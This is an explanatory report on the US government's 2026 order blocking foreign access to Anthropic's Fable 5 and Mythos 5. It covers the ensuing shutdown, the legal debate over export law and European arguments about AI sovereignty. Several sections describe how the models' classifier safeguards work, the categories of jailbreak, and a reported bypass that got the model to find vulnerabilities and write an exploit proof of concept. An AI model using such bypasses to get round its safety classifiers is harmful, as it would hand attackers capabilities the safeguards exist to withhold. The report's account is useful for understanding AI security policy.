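# The US block on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the European debate on AI sovereignty (2026)

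## Background: the models, export controls and AI sovereignty

On 12 June 2026 the United States Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Many Europeans took the episode as a warning because it showed that Washington could cut off allied countries' access to AI within hours and without notice.

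The practical loss in Europe was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and the order did not affect Anthropic's older models, as the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained on the first evening. But the precedent alarmed politicians. Europeans had talked for some time about an American "kill switch", which the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) defines as the immediate remote suspension of all or part of a digital service. The council cited two earlier cases. Adobe suspended its software services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order by President Trump, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him in 2025. The June order was broader than either, covering the citizens of every country except the United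 States, including its allies. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, that Europe's dependence was something "we have always known, but never really felt".

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are two versions of the same frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards removed, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had begun that programme in April, when it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software.

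The safeguards on Fable 5 rely largely on classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor requests and answers. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. The same happens when someone appears to be collecting answers in bulk to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the switch to Opus 4.8 happens in under 5 per cent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.

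The order meant that Glasswing partners lost a specialist security tool, while everyone else lost a general-purpose model that outperformed its rivals at programming and at long office and research tasks in Anthropic's own tests. Stripe, a payments company with early access, reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

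A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one gets the model to do something that was probably harmless, since the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many innocent requests along with the dangerous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would in effect give the public something close to Mythos 5. Outside testers had found no such jailbreak by the launch, after more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting weaknesses), though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic conceded from the start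 that probably nobody can rule such jailbreaks out. A report of a jailbreak, whose seriousness is disputed, led to the June order.

### Why access mattered for security

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider steal data or take control of a machine. Finding vulnerabilities used to require scarce, expensive experts. Mythos-class models do it well. They can also write exploits, the code that takes advantage of vulnerabilities, and carry out other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines inside it.

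There is better evidence for this ability than Anthropic's own advertising. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that the AI Security Institute had tested and verified the company's claim that Mythos could find previously unknown vulnerabilities. In *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, an August article that looks back on the June order, Nolan (2026) also describes tests in which the model carried out entire attacks without human help.

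The same ability helps defenders. An organisation that runs the model on its own software can find and fix the holes before an attacker with an equally good model exploits them. That lead may be short. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown similar capabilities within weeks of the April announcement, and that models open to all were following fast. A few weeks of early access are therefore valuable to a bank or a power company, and being excluded for that long is a disadvantage. European organisations would still benefit when an American partner repaired software that everyone uses, but nobody abroad was going to check the programs that a French hospital or a German grid operator had written for itself. This is why European governments and firms had been seeking access to Mythos well before June, and why the French council called dependence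 on foreign models a first-order vulnerability.

### Hosted access and downloaded weights

The US government could end the use of these models abroad because of the way Anthropic supplies them. A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set during a long and expensive process called training. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Each request takes far less computing power than training, but serving millions of people still fills data centres. The chips and data centres needed for training and inference are usually called compute.

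With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. A user in Lyon sends a question over the internet to a data centre, where the provider runs the model and sends back only the answer. Since the provider has to process every request, it can stop serving one customer or the whole world, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do so.

Buying through an intermediary does not give much protection against a cut-off. Anthropic also offers Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it had to restore access there too after the order ended. Having the servers nearby does not help much either, because an American company has to obey American orders wherever its machines are. The French council warned that hosting data and compute on French soil might give France some leverage in negotiations with Washington, but would not prevent a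 cut-off of American services.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once a hospital has downloaded a copy, neither the developer nor its government can shut it off or recall it. The developer can only stop publishing new versions, and its government can forbid it to publish them. A government could still try to outlaw the model's use or restrict the supply of chips to run it on, but those measures work slowly and leave the existing installation running in the meantime.

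That security means giving up some capability and taking on more work. Anthropic has not published the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so anyone who wanted those models had to accept hosted access. Anyone who runs an open-weight model must find the compute and the engineers, and the copy does not improve, so after a year it may be well behind the hosted models that competitors rent. Wachter thought the trade-off could still be a good one for Europe. She favoured smaller, more efficient models that need smaller data centres, and questioned whether closing a performance gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. Her argument is persuasive for routine office work but weaker for cybersecurity, where a defender with the second-best model may miss a flaw that an attacker with the best one finds.

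As a middle course, a company can supply its model for customers to install on their own premises. Mistral, a Paris company and the best-known European developer of such models, bases much of its sales pitch on the control this gives customers.

### Export controls

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Until 2026, American controls affected AI mainly by restricting chips, especially Nvidia's most advanced processors, which the US government tried to keep from China.

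The June order was the first such measure aimed at specific AI models, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. The French council saw in it an extension of the chip policy, since Chinese laboratories had probably used distillation to catch up with American ones. For the customer, though, the two kinds of control differ in much the same way as downloaded weights and hosted access. A ban on chips stops the next shipment and leaves the chips already delivered at work, whereas a ban on a hosted model stops a service in the middle of its use. (Whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet is an "export" at all is a legal problem of its own.)

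### Three meanings of AI sovereignty

European reactions to the order came quickly, and nearly all called for "sovereignty". In the broadest sense, AI sovereignty is a country's ability to keep using the AI it depends on and to make its own choices about it. People disagree about how much of that AI a country must build itself, and they did so well before June. The term has three main meanings in the debate.

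The most demanding is to **build everything at home**. Kendall attributed this view to other countries and described it as owning the entire "AI stack": energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls this the "harder" notion and judges it prohibitively costly and unnecessary for most countries. Figures on computing capacity support that judgement. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, puts about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States, 15 per cent in China and roughly 10 per cent everywhere else. It adds that Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so on a strict reading even the United States does not meet this standard. Politicians who invoke this ideal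 usually want one layer of the stack, most often the models. Jordan Bardella, the president of France's far-right National Rally, argued the day after the order that countries without their own models would depend more and more on the choices of other powers (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*).

A more modest aim is to **own enough to keep essential services running**. When the European Commission presented its own plans in early June, some days before the order, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of the technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable. Stanford HAI accepts a limited amount of domestic computing capacity as a fallback for this purpose, but warns that the drawbacks of going much further soon outweigh the benefits. In a March debate recorded in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the British MP Martin Wrigley offered a practical test of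 whether technology is sovereign, which is that a foreign power could not switch it off.

Wrigley's test is useful because it separates control from origin. A British hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers passes, although nobody in Britain built the model, while a British company that sells an application dependent on hosted access to Fable 5 fails. The test does not specify how good the protected system has to be or which services count as essential, and the cost of this kind of sovereignty depends almost entirely on those two things.

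Finally, sovereignty can mean **assured access plus a substitute**. Song and colleagues want governments to secure access to the best models from any country and keep some reserve capacity in case a foreign supplier drops out. They argue that a country that shuts itself off from frontier AI to be independent ends up weaker, because it must defend itself and run its economy with worse tools than its rivals. Some European researchers drew a similar conclusion after the order. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that researchers were split. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought that Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

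The June block exposed a weakness in that approach. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the company had to obey the US government regardless of its promises to customers. An agreement with Washington might offer more protection, if Washington kept to it. Stanford HAI had warned in February that looser forms of sovereignty could create a false sense of security, since the vendor keeps the strategic leverage. Much therefore depends on the choice of substitute, and a second American provider is a poor one when the risk is an order from the US government.

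Many speakers combine these meanings or shift between them. Kendall rejected self-sufficiency for Britain and spoke of fewer "over dependencies" and more resilience, which is close to protecting essential services. She also wanted Britain to become an indispensable partner in the world's technology supply and so gain leverage over the other partners. Companies generally use the word to mean that they can run a model on their own premises and keep control of their data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, complained that every minister who appeared before it had defined technology sovereignty differently. Her favourite definition, which Form Ventures' *When “sovereignty” means everything, it means nothing* quotes from the Financial Times, was that "it means exactly what you want it to mean". This report uses the term as each speaker does.

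## The order of 12 June 2026 and the 18-day shutdown

American security officials already distrusted Anthropic when Fable 5 came out, largely because of how it had shared Mythos Preview. In April the company gave that model to 12 American technology and financial firms and then, in consultation with the security agencies, to some 40 more US software companies. Later in the spring it sent the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest reconstruction of the affair, reports that Anthropic cut the firm off quickly when the government asked, and that SK Telecom, the company named in some press accounts, denied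 any link with China. It also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 would come out on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new frontier models. On 10 June, the day after the launch, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated the model's safety controls, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). However, a different report reached the White House.

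That report came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 that week, found a way around its cyber safeguards and notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had been leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

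Herrera and Nolan attribute this version to two people familiar with Amazon. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also reported that Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Axios found that at least five other companies also called senior officials to raise the alarm that evening or the next morning.

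Accounts of Friday 12 June differ over when the warning came. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it would not explain. Anthropic let the deadline pass. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with officials by phone that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision.

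The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report on the text, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed. He cited powers meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence, but lawyers have disputed that legal basis.

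Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* links the 90 minutes to this letter, but more detailed accounts link them to the earlier phone call. The order in the letter took effect immediately, and users had lost both models by about 10 pm.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Serving a controlled product to a customer in Lyon is an export that needs a licence. Serving it to a French engineer in Chicago also needs one, because the "deemed export" rule in American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals among its users to keep the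 models running for everyone.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed every foreigner in the United States. A passport check alone could not have identified foreigners with permanent residence, who count as US persons under these rules. Business customers were even harder to screen, because one company account may serve employees of a dozen nationalities, and an app built on Fable 5 passes on questions from people who don't deal directly with Anthropic.

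Anthropic might have restored the models after a few days for customers who could vouch for the citizenship of their staff, but this group would have been very small. When Lutnick later cleared a list of American organisations, he had to exempt their foreign employees as well, which suggests that a strict nationality rule was hard to apply even inside vetted American companies. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

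Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own staff. The order covered its foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work, and for two weeks the company could not lawfully give them access without a licence. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, observed that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes confusion among staff as managers changed their explanation several times. Some employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and others that someone had found a serious security hole.

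### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI "czar", gave the government's account on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak that made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the control after Amodei refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

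On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company had reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June, after two weeks with the evidence, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how a vulnerability could be exploited, a detail its first statement had left out.

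Security teams call such code a proof of concept. They write it to check that a flaw is real and that a fix works, but an attacker can use it as a starting point. This ability concerned Amazon, according to several people cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

To find out how much the jailbreak had added, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. The exploit demonstration was easier, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could produce it, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no capability they could not already get from other models, including a Chinese one.

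Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but there is some outside support for it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and told Axios that the official reaction was "way out of line" with what they contained. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask, which is what the model is for. Her reading matches Anthropic's, but she got the report from the company, so she was not entirely independent. On Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts wrote in an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director that finding vulnerabilities was not unique to Anthropic's models, and that many of the signatories used other models for it every day.

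The government has published nothing comparable. The news site Semafor, which Nolan cites, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would make the case much more serious, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

There is a better argument for the government's position than the one Sacks made. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 keep the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considers too dangerous to release. A flaw in those safeguards is therefore worrying even if the first person to exploit it finds nothing valuable, because the next person might. A similar flaw in GPT-5.5 would matter less if that model had less dangerous abilities. One administration official made a similar argument, telling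 Axios that no other model on the market met the bar set by Mythos.

Anthropic replies that Amazon's jailbreak was minor and unlocked only work that the filters block as a precaution. By the end of June, testers had still not found a universal jailbreak. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument. The finding probably justified an urgent repair, but it is hard to see how it justified withdrawing the model from everyone. That judgement could change if the government has evidence it has not made public.

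Whether Amodei "refused", as Sacks put it, depends partly on what the word means. Politico also reported that he resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, so it seems well established that he refused to withdraw it. It is more doubtful that he refused to fix the fault, since engineers can hardly train and test a new filter in 90 minutes, and Anthropic did build one in the weeks that followed.

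### The talks and the return of the models

Amodei spent the weekend on the phone trying to get the decision reversed. Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials on Monday. Sacks wrote publicly that the issue "should be easily resolved" and that the next move was up to Anthropic. By Tuesday, the talks had ended without agreement.

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, one obstacle was that officials demanded guardrails nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many outside experts say no AI company knows how to build those. No repair could satisfy officials while they held to that demand.

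The solution was to agree on how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone acts. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on such a deal, with a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. Pressure also came from Congress. In a letter to Commerce that day, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole American AI industry. Bessent and Lutnick helped calm the dispute, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

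Mythos 5 came back first, even though it is the more dangerous version, because the government could choose who received it. On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it. He attached a list of organisations and lifted the licence requirement for them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list included more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic gave no number and described the recipients as a "set of U.S. organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". The Commerce Department's spokesman, Benno Kass, stressed the speed, saying the department had worked for "just two weeks" to protect American security and the country's lead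 in AI.

The relief was limited and easy to reverse. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5, even for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By the following day, other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to release, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed.

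On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

It is less clear who regained access to Mythos 5. Bove describes both models as returning to their respective users, as before the order. But on 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 only for the American organisations on the approved list, and that it was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not specify for whom. Foreign security teams that had been using Mythos may therefore still have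 lacked access after the export control ended.

#### The new filter and its test

As a technical concession, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Like the existing classifiers, it passes such requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

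The figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how well the filter would resist a new one. Anthropic's announcement also omits the number of attempts the figure is based on. The filter flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but did not say how common they were.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, also examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This verdict comes from the company rather than from CAISI, so it calls for some caution. If it is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because its own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly made the order necessary.

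The filter was only part of the settlement. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, the German broadcaster DW reported from a letter seen by Reuters. In its own announcement the company promised the government:

- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
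- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work with other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. An agreed scale in June would at least have given the two sides a shared measure for their dispute, but it would not have bound the government. Anthropic's promises on testing are also voluntary. The company had said from the first evening that the state should be able to block unsafe models,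 but under a law with clear and fair procedures, and no such law was in place when it got its models back.

### Was the Pentagon quarrel behind the order?

Some critics doubted that the jailbreak was the real reason for the order. Earlier in the year Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given to an American business. Military contractors could no longer use the models in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and the case was still open when Lutnick's letter arrived.

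The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, encouraged the suspicion. Two days after the order, he recalled that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever", and wrote, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." Fortune (2026) reported that while Anthropic's engineers were in Washington, the department also announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers' models. Sacks had accused the company the previous October of frightening people about AI to win favourable regulation. The order applied only to Anthropic, although its rivals' models could find the same flaws. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

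Sacks denied any connection, and the sequence of events partly supports his denial. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had no obvious interest in wrecking the company. Bessent and Lutnick, who handled the matter, later helped to end it. The NSA's worries about foreign access to Mythos arose separately, from the partner list. The government's treatment of OpenAI also suggests a wider policy. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, though it complained that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request, but unlike OpenAI, it had not complied.

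Hegseth's post shows that he was pleased, but not that he caused the order. The quarrel most likely affected how the government acted more than whether it acted. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes and read its objections as a "lack of seriousness", whereas officials who trusted the company might have given it a week to train a filter.

### Costs to customers and later restrictions

Nobody seems to have measured how much the shutdown harmed Anthropic's customers, so the evidence is anecdotal. Axios reported that developers found automated jobs frozen halfway through and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic had promised subscribers on several paid plans Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, but they got only three days of it. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in these plans until 7 July, for up to half of a user's weekly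 allowance, and charged for it separately after that.

Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes technology for lawsuits and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. The start-up claimed that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. This was a striking claim about a product that had been on the market for three days. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers' firm noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court tested the claim or ruled on whether the order had been lawful.

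There are only estimates of the ban's effect on Anthropic itself. An analyst at the forecasting company FutureSearch modelled the company's value 90 days ahead and put the pessimistic case at about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it, with the median close to $1.1 trillion. The ban mainly lowered the pessimistic estimate, and the analyst thought a quarter to a half of that damage would remain because the government could impose another ban. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards it could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

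Commerce does not appear to have issued another order of this kind by early December 2026. For its next major AI restriction, in November, it returned to hardware. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule that limits sales of American AI chips to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

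Although the government has issued no second order, it has not necessarily given up control over new models. An official told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. Anthropic has since promised government testers early access, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked. A person familiar with the June events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not risk a fight with the White House. If that is right, officials may seldom need another letter like Lutnick's, and customers abroad may never learn that a model was late because Washington asked for a delay.

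## Does using a model over the internet count as an export?

Lutnick's order rested on export law, which applies only to exports. When a customer in Lyon uses Fable 5, text travels to France, but the model stays on the provider's servers. If that counts as an export, Commerce can cut off foreign users of any American model by sending one letter. Otherwise, most of the June order probably lacked a legal basis. No court has ruled on this. The published legal analysis mostly goes against the government, except where foreigners handle the weights themselves.

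### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology under the Export Administration Regulations. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Ordinarily, an exporter checks its product and the destination against the regulations to see whether it needs a licence. For cases that the regulations' lists do not cover, BIS can send a company a confidential notice, called an is-informed letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports.

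BIS must first decide there is an unacceptable risk of a use that the regulations guard against, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. It then writes to the exporter, and the requirement applies at once. The company must stop the exports or apply for a licence, or risk criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had to submit an application that mentioned the letter through the bureau's online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or withdrawing it.

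The letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, as it often would for a new regulation. Rozenshtein notes that such letters are meant to avoid this delay. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, do not have to approve the letter either.

Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that those letters concerned specific customers suspected of weapons work and were often followed by public restrictions. A chipmaker that received one lost some of its Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

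### The two provisions Lutnick cited

One provision cited in the letter, the export regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go or be diverted to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. It covers a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians and Belgians, especially as Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use for the models.

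The risk of diversion only partly explains a ban on foreigners. Commerce could argue that diversion can start anywhere, since a Chinese intelligence officer might pose as a Belgian customer or pay one to pass on answers. Axios reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", so he apparently had something like this in mind. But an American can pass on answers just as easily, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, pointed out that the order did not stop a US person from questioning the model and forwarding the results to a foreigner.

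Lutnick's other authority came from the Export Control Reform Act itself. Its provision at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a description that fits a frontier model much better. According to the Miami Herald, the government had never used these powers before. Section 4817(b)(2)(B) provides for consultation between agencies and public notice when the government identifies an emerging technology to control. Commerce might argue that an interim control can come before these steps, which would explain the word "interim", but it has not done so publicly.

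Lutnick needed to act quickly and for a broad purpose. Section 744.22 allows a fast, private letter, but for a narrow purpose, while Section 4817 has a broad purpose but a slower procedure. It is doubtful that he could combine the two provisions to get both speed and breadth.

### What exactly crosses the border?

Even if Commerce chose the right provisions, it still needs an export. Section 734.13 of the regulations defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States, or releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is a deemed export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. Lutnick relied on both definitions and also covered transfers of the models between and within foreign countries.

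In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent?*, Hoefer (2026) asks what exactly the export is, and notes that the regulations suit the transfer of a file better than a service that anyone can call at any time. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, particular dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

#### The weights

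Export law fits a model's weights best. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without Anthropic, so emailing them to Paris is much like shipping a machine there. According to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, giving a copy of the weights to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is probably a release of technology.

The deemed-export rule covers source code, the form of a program that programmers write, but excludes object code, the form that a computer executes and people can hardly read. A defence lawyer might argue that it excludes weights too, because they are long lists of numbers that nobody can read. The Biden administration had avoided this problem with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put certain weights on the control list as technology. The new entry, 4E091, covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational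 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, complaining that it would have "stifled American innovation". A year later Lutnick had no working list entry for weights, which may be why he turned to a letter.

A control on the weights alone would have left Fable 5 available to the public, since customers never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign staff.

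#### Dangerous answers

A model's answers do reach the user, so they fit the ordinary meaning of "release". The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore count as technology. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack program for a customer in Minsk, that might count as an export by Anthropic.

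This argument supports a ban on certain answers, which Anthropic's filters already try to block. To ban all foreign use on the same ground, Commerce would have to show that the filters were so poor that nothing short of a full ban would work, and the two sides disagreed about that. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick named the two models in his order but did not mention their answers or any controlled item that those answers might help to build. Answers that no one has requested do not exist yet, so a foreign user has at most potential access to them, and BIS has previously said that potential access is not a release.

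#### Any use of the running model

The order went further and covered even ordinary uses, such as translating a menu. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the law to the "mere usage" of a model. The main obstacle to that expansion is the bureau's own past opinions. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), reports that BIS took a similar view of hosted software. A company that let foreigners use a program on an American server was not exporting it, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

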